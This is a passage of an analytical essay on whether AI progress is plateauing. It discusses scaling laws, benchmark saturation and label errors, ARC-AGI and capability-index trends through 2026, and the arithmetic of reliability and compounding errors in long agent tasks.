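Efficiency also improved, as Thompson and colleagues had hoped. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching a landmark 2012 network took 44 times less compute by 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given ImageNet result every nine months. At that rate, a $100 billion bill would fall to about $1 billion in five years. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months for the halving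 time.

Object detection is a fairer test of the forecast, because researchers kept working on it. The standard benchmark, MS COCO, measures how well a network locates and identifies every object in a photograph. The 2020 paper put the best error at 46.7% and calculated that reaching 30% would take a billion times the compute. By 2023, Zong, Song and Liu had reached 34% in *DETRs with Collaborative Hybrid Assignments Training*, with a network of roughly 300 million parameters. According to the 2020 paper's curve, this should have taken about 3 million times the compute of the 2020 record, but nobody used anything close to that.

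The curve was too steep partly because it compared published networks that differed in many other ways. Compute explained only 43% of the variation in their ImageNet results. Many had also trained on the same 1.2 million labelled photographs, so their developers were enlarging the network without adding data, which makes improvement level off sooner. Baidu's controlled experiment increased network size and data together. Its error fell as data^(−0.309), while the best network size grew as data^0.573. If compute is proportional to data times network size, error fell as compute^(−0.196). Halving the error would take about 34 times the compute, much closer to the theoretical 16 than to 500. Thompson and colleagues correctly found that one way of improving was becoming too expensive, but their curve could not show how much other ways would help.

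### Speech recognition and translation

Speech recognition got close to human accuracy early, and recognition of English has improved more slowly since. In 2016, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system got 5.9% of words wrong in recorded telephone calls, the same as professional transcribers. A year later, Saon and colleagues at IBM tested several transcribers on the same calls, with a second person checking their work, and the best got 5.1% wrong. People mumble and interrupt each other, so even careful listeners disagree about what someone said. A test based on their transcripts therefore cannot distinguish between systems with error rates much lower than that.

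Radford and colleagues trained OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). For English, the last twelvefold increase in data removed only about one more error per hundred words. By then, Whisper's error rate was within a fraction of a percentage point of professional transcribers' on a sample of 25 recordings. The researchers could not tell whether additional data was becoming less useful or the network was too small to benefit from it.

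Across languages, however, Whisper's error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in the amount of training audio in a language. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.25, close to the 0.30 Baidu had measured five years earlier with a different design. English had nearly reached the human level on this curve, while many other languages were far behind because few transcribed recordings of them existed. English recognition has continued to improve since then, and by mid-2025 the best system on Hugging Face's leaderboard of openly available models averaged about 5.6% errors on the leaderboard's English tests, compared with 7.4% for the third version of Whisper.

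Translation had a more serious shortage of data. Baidu's network learned from 4.5 million German-English sentence pairs. At an exponent of 0.13, halving its errors would have taken about a billion pairs, far more than exist for most languages. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu and colleagues reported that Google's network already made 60% fewer errors on simple sentences than the company's previous software. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced parity with human translators for Chinese news. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk soon showed that this result depended on judging sentences one at a time. Raters who read whole documents preferred the human translations.

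Large language models avoided the shortage by learning mainly from ordinary text, which is far more plentiful than sentence pairs. The report titles from WMT, the main annual translation contest, reflect the change. The 2023 title described language models as "Here but Not Quite There Yet", the 2024 title included "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet", and the 2025 title included "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Extrapolating the curve for sentence pairs would have missed this change, because they were no longer the main input.

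Thompson and colleagues also put the best error for English-to-French translation at 54.4% and estimated that reducing it to 30% would take 100 billion times as much compute. The error is evidently 100 minus BLEU, a score for how closely the wording matches a reference translation. Most sentences have many good translations, so even an excellent human translator scores far below 100. Some of the predicted difficulty therefore came from the scoring method.

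### Radiology, Go and weather

Radiology is often the next example after self-driving cars. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because networks would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. According to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), US radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015.

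The software has done better than those figures suggest. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) compared AI-supported breast screening with the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with the usual method, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Mousa attributes the continued demand for radiologists partly to regulation and insurance, and partly to their other work, such as talking to patients and advising other doctors. Hinton's prediction was narrower, since it concerned how well networks would read images rather than how many radiologists hospitals would need.

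Part of the delay does fit the argument about self-driving cars. In 2018 Zech and colleagues tested networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from other hospitals than on new images from the hospitals where they had trained. They had also learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, which helped them estimate how likely pneumonia was. More varied training data can reduce the problem, but a hospital still can't rely on a network just because it scored well elsewhere, and has to test it on its own X-rays.

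In Go, a change of method removed the limit. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing itself. Silver and colleagues report in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. They also trained a copy of the network on expert games. The copy predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day.

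Go suits self-play because the rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games, and every game has a clear winner. Driving and medicine lack these advantages. Even in Go, superhuman strength did not make programs completely reliable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged, even though ordinary amateurs could beat the opponent.

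Conventional weather forecasts, which calculate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers, had steadily gained about one day of useful range per decade, according to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015). In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of weather records, beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures, according to Lam and colleagues. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

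AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's 2026 hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. A single change of method therefore gained about a day, roughly what a decade of work used to gain in general forecasting. Hurricanes had seemed harder to forecast because they are rare and their strength depends on small details.

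Weather forecasting also has a limit that no method can remove, because small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow until the forecast is useless. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated that this limit is around two weeks for day-to-day forecasts. They also estimated that measuring today's weather ten times more accurately would extend useful forecasts by at most about five days. Unlike in most fields, researchers in weather forecasting have a physical reason to expect a ceiling and a rough idea of where it is.

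### Why each field seemed to level off

Returns to data and compute diminished throughout, but in most of these fields progress seemed to stop or slow for a more specific reason.

| Field | Apparent plateau | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition in English | Slower gains near the accuracy of human transcribers | Noise in the outcome, since listeners disagree |
| Speech recognition in smaller languages | Error rates well above those for English | Scarce data |
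| Image classification | About 91% on ImageNet since 2022 | A test near its ceiling, with many wrong labels |
| Translation | Slow gains from more sentence pairs | Scarce data, until language models replaced the method |
| Radiology | Hospitals still need radiologists ten years after Hinton's prediction | Slow adoption, and accuracy that varies between hospitals |
| Go | Programs that learned from human games fell behind | A method that self-play later replaced |
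| Weather | About one more day of useful forecast per decade | A method that neural networks are now replacing; noise in the outcome sets a limit at about two weeks |

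## When the test levels off and not the system

ImageNet accuracy stopped rising near 91% partly because so many of the test's labels are wrong. Language models have reached the limits of their tests much faster. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for researchers to rank them. After that, scores plateau whether or not the models are still improving.

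### Why a score out of 100 has to flatten

The table follows a hypothetical series of models whose ability grows by one unit every year on a scale with no upper limit. It converts ability into a test score with a logistic curve, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability)), so a model scores 50% when its ability matches the test's difficulty.

| Year | Ability | Score | Points gained | Score if 6.5% of the answer key is wrong |
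|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | – | 4% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 | 11% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 47% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 68% |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 82% |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 89% |
| 7 | 4 | 98% | 3 | 92% |
| 8 | 5 | 99% | 1 | 93% |

The first three years alone would suggest an acceleration, and the last four alone would suggest a plateau. When scores are near 100%, the error rate is more informative than the score. It fell from 4.7% to 1.8% to 0.7% over the last two years, a cut of more than 60% each year.

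ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids, has reached this stage. ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the nonprofit that runs the test, lists five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in October and November 2026, all scoring 98.5%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the same five models scored from 91.3% to 95.8%.

The real ceiling is often below 100%, because some answers in the key are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 6% of ImageNet's labels were wrong. Volkov and colleagues later found twice that share. MMLU, for years a standard test of language models, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues had experts recheck 5,700 of the questions. They estimated that 6.49%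 contained an error, such as a wrong key, an unclear question or more than one correct option, and that the figure for virology was 57%.

The last column of the table shows the effect on a model that never agrees with a faulty key. Such a model could score at most 93.5%, even if it made no mistakes. If its score rose from 90% to 92%, its apparent failures would fall by a fifth, but its own mistakes would fall by more than half, from 3.5% of the questions to 1.5%. Real models sometimes match a faulty key by luck, or because they have memorised the published answers. A score well above 93.5% is therefore a reason to suspect memorisation.

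### Steady gains that look like nothing, or like a leap

Pass-or-fail marking can hide improvement for a long time and then make it appear all at once. Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer, and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 60% to 75% to 90%, and its errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.6% to 6% to 35%.

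Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict, because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong answer 3%. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%, and a still larger one 6% and 5%. The loss on the right answer falls steadily, from 3.9 to 3.2 to 2.8, but only the largest model gets the question right.

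Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much information this marking destroys. They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, the correlation between training compute and the result. A correlation of 1 would mean that more compute always gave a better result.

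On ARC-Challenge, a science test unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers looked only at the probability of the right answer. The share fell to 40% when they compared that probability with those of the other options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Giving partial credit for confidence didn't restore it, because the probabilities of the wrong options also shift as models grow.

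A test's average can still be predictable when its individual questions are not. In December 2025, researchers at Apple showed this by skipping the loss and predicting accuracy directly from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero. Whenever compute grows by enough to halve the left-hand side, accuracy rises to its own square root. A model that starts at about 6% would go to 25%, 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. The formula is an ordinary power law with no break in it, yet the scores speed up and then flatten.

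Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the smaller training runs and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, and by 5.6 points on the worst benchmark, a set of school maths problems. The usual approach, which predicts the loss first and then converts it to accuracy, had errors about three times as large.

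These forecasts extend over only a factor of 6.7 in compute, which is about 16 months of growth at the fourfold annual rate of 2010 to 2024. They also work only once a model has enough compute to score clearly above chance, so they can't be used to predict when a score stuck near zero will start to rise. And they assume a fixed mix of training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on general web text alone, the models stayed near chance on maths and code. A forecaster who saw only those scores might have wrongly blamed the models' size instead of their training data.

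### When a harder test replaces a full one

ARC Prize has replaced its own test twice. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends partly on how many actions this takes. People can solve every game. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

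| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Before 24 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the July record, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the previous record.

In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. A plateau on ARC-AGI-1 would have shown very little about the model, because its score there could barely rise any further, even though it could still improve a lot on ARC-AGI-3.

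The early scores were misleading too. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released after the launch, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In the spring, someone could reasonably have concluded that newer models were making no progress on such games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* partly explains the jump that followed. Once a leading model figures out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, so success on each game comes almost all at once. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient, but in one setup GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

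That setup made a large difference to the score. In the standard setup, a model has to write down anything it will need to remember. The other setup, adapted to OpenAI's models, keeps their hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The same model scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one, so part of the model's apparent limit came from the limit on its memory during the test. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapted setup. ARC Prize's leaderboard also listed models from Google and Anthropic above 97%, so ARC-AGI-3 had little room left for higher scores as well.

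ARC Prize doesn't regard a full score as proof of AGI, since the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals. Researchers also design new tests around tasks that current models fail, so the first scores are low and have plenty of room to rise. A steep climb on a new test is good evidence that models have learned those tasks, but weaker evidence that their general ability is improving faster.

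The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often people judge the result at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model and between 17.9% and 21.3% for three others. Agents can now do many more of the projects, but this doesn't show that progress sped up, because a score that starts near 0% can rise faster and faster while ability improves steadily. In the invented series above, three equal steps in ability take a score from 5% to 50%.

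### Joining many tests on one scale

Researchers who want a longer record than any single test provides can join tests together. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the research group Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

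expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. Software searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores together.

This works only if the tests overlap. Suppose researchers gave older models an easy test and a medium one, and newer models the medium one and a hard one. They can use the medium test to measure how far ahead the newer models are, then use that gap to place the easy and hard tests on the same scale. Scores near 0% or 100% help little, so Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

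Tests vary a lot in slope, which is how quickly scores rise as models improve. ARC-AGI-1 and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same difficulty on the index, but a model needs about 13 index points to climb from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 35 on WeirdML. Models improving at a steady pace on the index would therefore take almost three times as long to make that climb on WeirdML.

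The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, so the index can show progress after scores on individual tests have reached theirs, and the leading models' values were still rising in 2026. But it reduces each model to one number, which hides differences in their strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on a test involving images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* refits the index with four separate skills, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for models.

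### Why "slowing" depends on the axis

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that no scale of general AI capability has units like degrees Celsius, where one degree is the same amount of warming at 20 degrees as at 30. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't call them 50% better.

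The size of a unit on the index depends on the choice of the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores equally well. Going from 50% to 88% is the same improvement as going from 88% to 98% under the logistic curve, but almost four times as large under the straight line.

ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much this can matter. The table compares the pace of improvement in two periods of 2026, first in percentage points and then on the logistic scale.

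| Period | Points per month | Logistic units per month |
|---|---|---|
| March to 24 July | 7 | 1.1 |
| 24 July to early September | 24 | 1.0 |

Progress more than tripled in speed on one axis and slowed slightly on the other. Epoch AI's FAQ gives a similar example. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, so the same progress could look linear in index points and exponential in task length.

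Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, since the index closely follows a simple ranking of the models. He worries more about the tests. Benchmarks published since 2024 concentrate on maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. They arrived just as developers began training models to reason at length. The index's acceleration in 2024 may therefore come partly from the new tests, although Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive.

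An earlier post, *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, describes the same difficulty within a single test. FrontierMath has 300 hard mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more than its predecessor, it may be much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required.

### Conclusions that hold on any axis

Stretching or squeezing an axis doesn't change the order of the models. If several generations failed to beat their predecessors on tests that were neither almost solved nor almost impossible, the line would be flat on every axis. The axis also doesn't affect whether a model has overtaken people on a particular task. Lewis's objection is therefore a serious problem for claims that progress is slowing or accelerating, but a much smaller one for the claim that it will stop below human level.

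Even ranking models can be impossible when they have different strengths. The post on the y-axis problem compares a model that solves about 40% of FrontierMath's ordinary problems and 20% of its hardest with one that solves 60% of the ordinary problems and 5% of the hardest. Which model is better at mathematics depends on what someone wants to use it for.

Costs have natural units. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest reasoning setting and 17.5% for $38,166 at its low setting. The highest setting was both better and cheaper, whatever a percentage point is worth. Comparing prices across models of different quality is harder. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) does so with an estimated capability scale. Its price index doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, but errors in the capability estimates still affect it. Measuring the price of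 reaching a fixed score on a fixed test avoids that problem.

Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary because people care directly about money and jobs, though they also depend on regulation and on how quickly firms adopt the technology. The Remote Labor Index avoids some of these influences by counting finished projects. Its percentage depends on which projects the researchers chose, so 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelance work. But for each project, people judged whether the agent's work was as good as the professional's, so researchers can check which kinds of project still fail.

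## Rare cases, compounding errors and the cost of reliability

On the Remote Labor Index, an agent gets no credit for a project that is almost good enough. Some jobs are stricter still, because one mistake can cost more than hundreds of correct decisions are worth. Engineers often count reliability in nines. A success rate of 99% has two nines and 99.9% has three, so each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Rare situations can make the next nine extremely expensive to reach, but in a long task an extra nine is worth much more than the small rise in the success rate suggests.

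### Why rare cases make nines expensive

Suppose software answers customers' questions, and gets one right only if the same kind of question appeared in its training data. Some kinds come up every day and others once in several years. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner of this type. If kind *i* makes up a share θᵢ of all questions, the chance that the next question is of a kind the learner has never seen is

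error after n examples = Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

Each term is the chance that kind *i* comes up next, multiplied by the chance that none of the *n* examples included it.

If the frequency of each kind of question falls as 1/rank², the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on. After *n* examples, the learner has probably seen every kind with a share above 1/*n*, which is roughly the √*n* most common kinds. The rarer kinds together make up about 1/√*n* of questions, so the error rate is also about 1/√*n*. Hutter's more exact figure is 0.886/√*n*.

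| Failure rate | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80 |
| 1% | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 800,000 |
| 0.01% | 80 million |
| 0.001% | 8 billion |

Each additional nine of reliability multiplies the data the learner needs by 100. The learner keeps improving, but going from four nines (99.99%) to five (99.999%) takes 99% of all the data used to reach five.

The price depends heavily on how long the tail is.

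| How common the different kinds are | Exponent | Data needed for one more nine |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency falls as 1/rank^1.1 | 0.09 | 100 billion times as much |
| Frequency falls as 1/rank² | 0.5 | 100 times as much |
| Frequency falls exponentially with rank | 1 | 10 times as much |
| A fixed number of equally common kinds | None (exponential fall) | 2.3 more examples per kind |

In the last row, each extra nine of reliability takes a fixed amount of extra data instead of a multiple of the data already collected. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* finds that the error also eventually falls exponentially when some kinds are more common than others, as long as the number of kinds is finite. A model can therefore become very reliable at a narrow job with a limited set of situations using a moderate amount of data, while an open-ended job keeps producing new situations.

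Hutter's learner is worse off than a real developer in two ways. First, it has to wait for rare cases to turn up at random. If developers could seek them out and collect one example of each kind, starting with the most common, another nine of reliability in the 1/rank² example would require 10 times as many examples instead of 100 times as many. Second, the learner only memorises, whereas a neural network can often handle a new case because it resembles familiar ones.

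Language models may improve slowly for a reason other than the long tail. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial languages in which some grammatical rules are much rarer than others. Rare rules produce the same exponents as in Hutter's model when a network classifies sentences. But when it predicts the next token, they change the level at which the loss flattens out, not the exponent. The slow improvement then comes from relationships between distant words, which a network needs more data to detect.

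### The argument that reliability is unaffordable

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) apply similar arithmetic to language models and find far larger resource requirements. They start with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates quantities by random sampling. Its error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times the computation, which scientists already find burdensome. For language models, they use the exponents OpenAI published in 2020, which were 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute. At an exponent of 0.1, a tenfold cut takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. At 0.05, it takes 10²⁰ times, which would require 33 years of fourfold annual growth. They conclude that raising language models to scientific standards of reliability is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

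Coveney and Succi accept that larger models keep getting better, because the exponents are still positive. They consider the debate about a literal wall "comparatively marginal" and object instead to the resources that further improvement requires.

The calculation treats the loss as an error rate. But a model that predicts "large" where the text has "big" has a higher loss without making a mistake. Coveney and Succi concede that the two are not equivalent, and that a wrong guess about the next word is often harmless, especially in the middle of a chain of reasoning that the model can still revise. The figure of 10²⁰ therefore applies to a tenfold cut in loss, and a tenfold cut in wrong answers could require much less or much more.

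Critics also objected that the 2020 exponents look small because the fitted formula had no floor, meaning a level of loss that scaling cannot remove. With a floor, the exponent for the rest of the loss is closer to one third, so halving that part takes only 8 times the resources. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that a floor makes the returns from scaling worse, because at large scale it makes up most of the loss and the total barely falls.

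Their arithmetic is right, but they count the floor as part of the shortfall. Suppose the floor is 10% of the starting loss and the exponent is one third. After a millionfold increase in resources, another eightfold increase would lower the total loss by only 4%. But by then the model would have removed 99% of the loss above the floor, and the eightfold increase would halve the remaining 1%. If the floor exists because text is partly unpredictable, it contains no correctable mistakes. If it comes from the training method, the objection is stronger, but a better method could lower the floor.

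Succi and colleagues add a theoretical reason to expect small exponents. In a theory they cite, the exponent is about 4/*d*, where *d* is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. They put *d* at around 100 for language models, which gives 0.04. However, they introduce 4/*d* as a lower bound, so the exponent could be larger.

### Why long tasks reward small gains

A model that gets each step of a task right with probability *p* completes *t* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ᵗ, if the steps are independent and it never corrects itself. Setting this to one half gives the length of task it finishes half the time:

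length = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99.9% to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but lets it complete tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the length of task a model can complete may be a better guide to its economic value than short tests, because employers usually pay people for their time.

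Returns still diminish under this formula. Task length is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate per step. If that rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the data, a model needs 100 times the data to complete tasks 10 times longer. If it is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05, ten times the compute would lengthen tasks by only 12%. Developers need rapidly growing inputs or better methods for task length to grow exponentially over time.

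To test how long models stay accurate, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first.

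All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones, though testing only the first turn would have shown little difference between them.

Reasoning before answering made a far bigger difference. In another experiment, the researchers named many words in a single turn and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model managed more than six words, not even Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

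| Model, with reasoning | Longest list | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The last column applies the formula in reverse, so it assumes a constant failure rate. The failure rates per step for a list of 120 and a list of 2,176 differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

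These results also bear on Coveney and Succi's assumption that the method stays the same. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, a version of it that reasons, managed more than 100. By the formula, that is at least a 25-fold cut in the failure rate per step. If errors fell only with the 0.05 exponent, the same cut would have taken about 10²⁸ times the compute. Coveney and Succi say that their analysis covers only ordinary language models. DeepSeek-R1 escaped the problem on this task, at least, though they doubt that systems built from such models can.

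Adding numbers is a very artificial task. Sinha and colleagues say success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, where the right next step is often unclear.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Real steps aren't independent. In the turn-by-turn experiment, models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because the conversation got longer and partly because it contained their own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history, did worse after one with errors.

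This likely happens because models learn during pretraining to continue the pattern of a text, and a text full of wrong sums tends to continue with another wrong sum. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking models to recheck their previous totals was less effective. The Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of space in their context windows, and the reasoning Qwen3 models sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

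Agents doing more realistic work also make mistakes in clusters. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and biological data analysis. Where they had labels for every step, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Some of this clustering may reflect difficulty, since a hard task produces many mistakes even if none causes the next. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes, because they inserted the errors themselves.

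If one mistake ruins a task, it doesn't matter how many follow. Clustering then makes the formula too pessimistic, because the same average number of errors falls on fewer runs and more runs have none. Clustering does harm when the agent could still have recovered from its first mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. Programming agents often missed their errors but recovered because the software environment gave them useful feedback. Agents operating computers were more likely to notice that something was wrong, but they stayed stuck because they lacked such feedback.

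The formula also assumes that an agent is as likely to fail late in a task as early on. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed this as a starting point for interpreting METR's data on software tasks, but withdrew it in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis in which the risk of failure falls as the work proceeds. The reanalysis uses the formula

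success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

where *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the length the agent completes half the time. A constant risk corresponds to *k* = 1. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

| | Constant risk | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a task ten times as long as *T* | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| Length completed 99% of the time | *T*/69 | *T*/1,200 | *T*/93,000 |

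On long tasks, agents do much better than the simple formula predicts. The agents may be recovering from mistakes, or the tasks may vary in difficulty, so that the runs that haven't failed after an hour are mostly on easy tasks.

For very reliable work, the new estimate is more pessimistic but much less certain. Taken literally, it implies that a person who completes half of all eight-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks lasting a third of a second. Ord notes that another formula fits the data slightly better and gives a task length for 99% reliability that is 20 times as long. Nobody can work out which tasks an agent would complete 99% of the time from tasks it completes about half the time.

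### Checking and trying again

Coveney and Succi treat a model's first answer as final. Suppose instead that a model succeeds 90% of the time, its attempts are independent, and a perfect check catches every failure. A second attempt raises the success rate to 99% and a third to 99.9%. Each additional nine requires allowing one more attempt, though most tasks succeed on the first.

An imperfect check limits how reliable the accepted answers can be. If it accepts one in every 100 wrong answers, about 0.1% of the accepted answers will be wrong. Allowing more attempts won't lower that rate, because the model tries again only when the check rejects an answer. Lowering it requires a better check or a better model.

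Voting can replace a check when no one knows the right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks is moved between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers sent a new request for each move to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length. Each request contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

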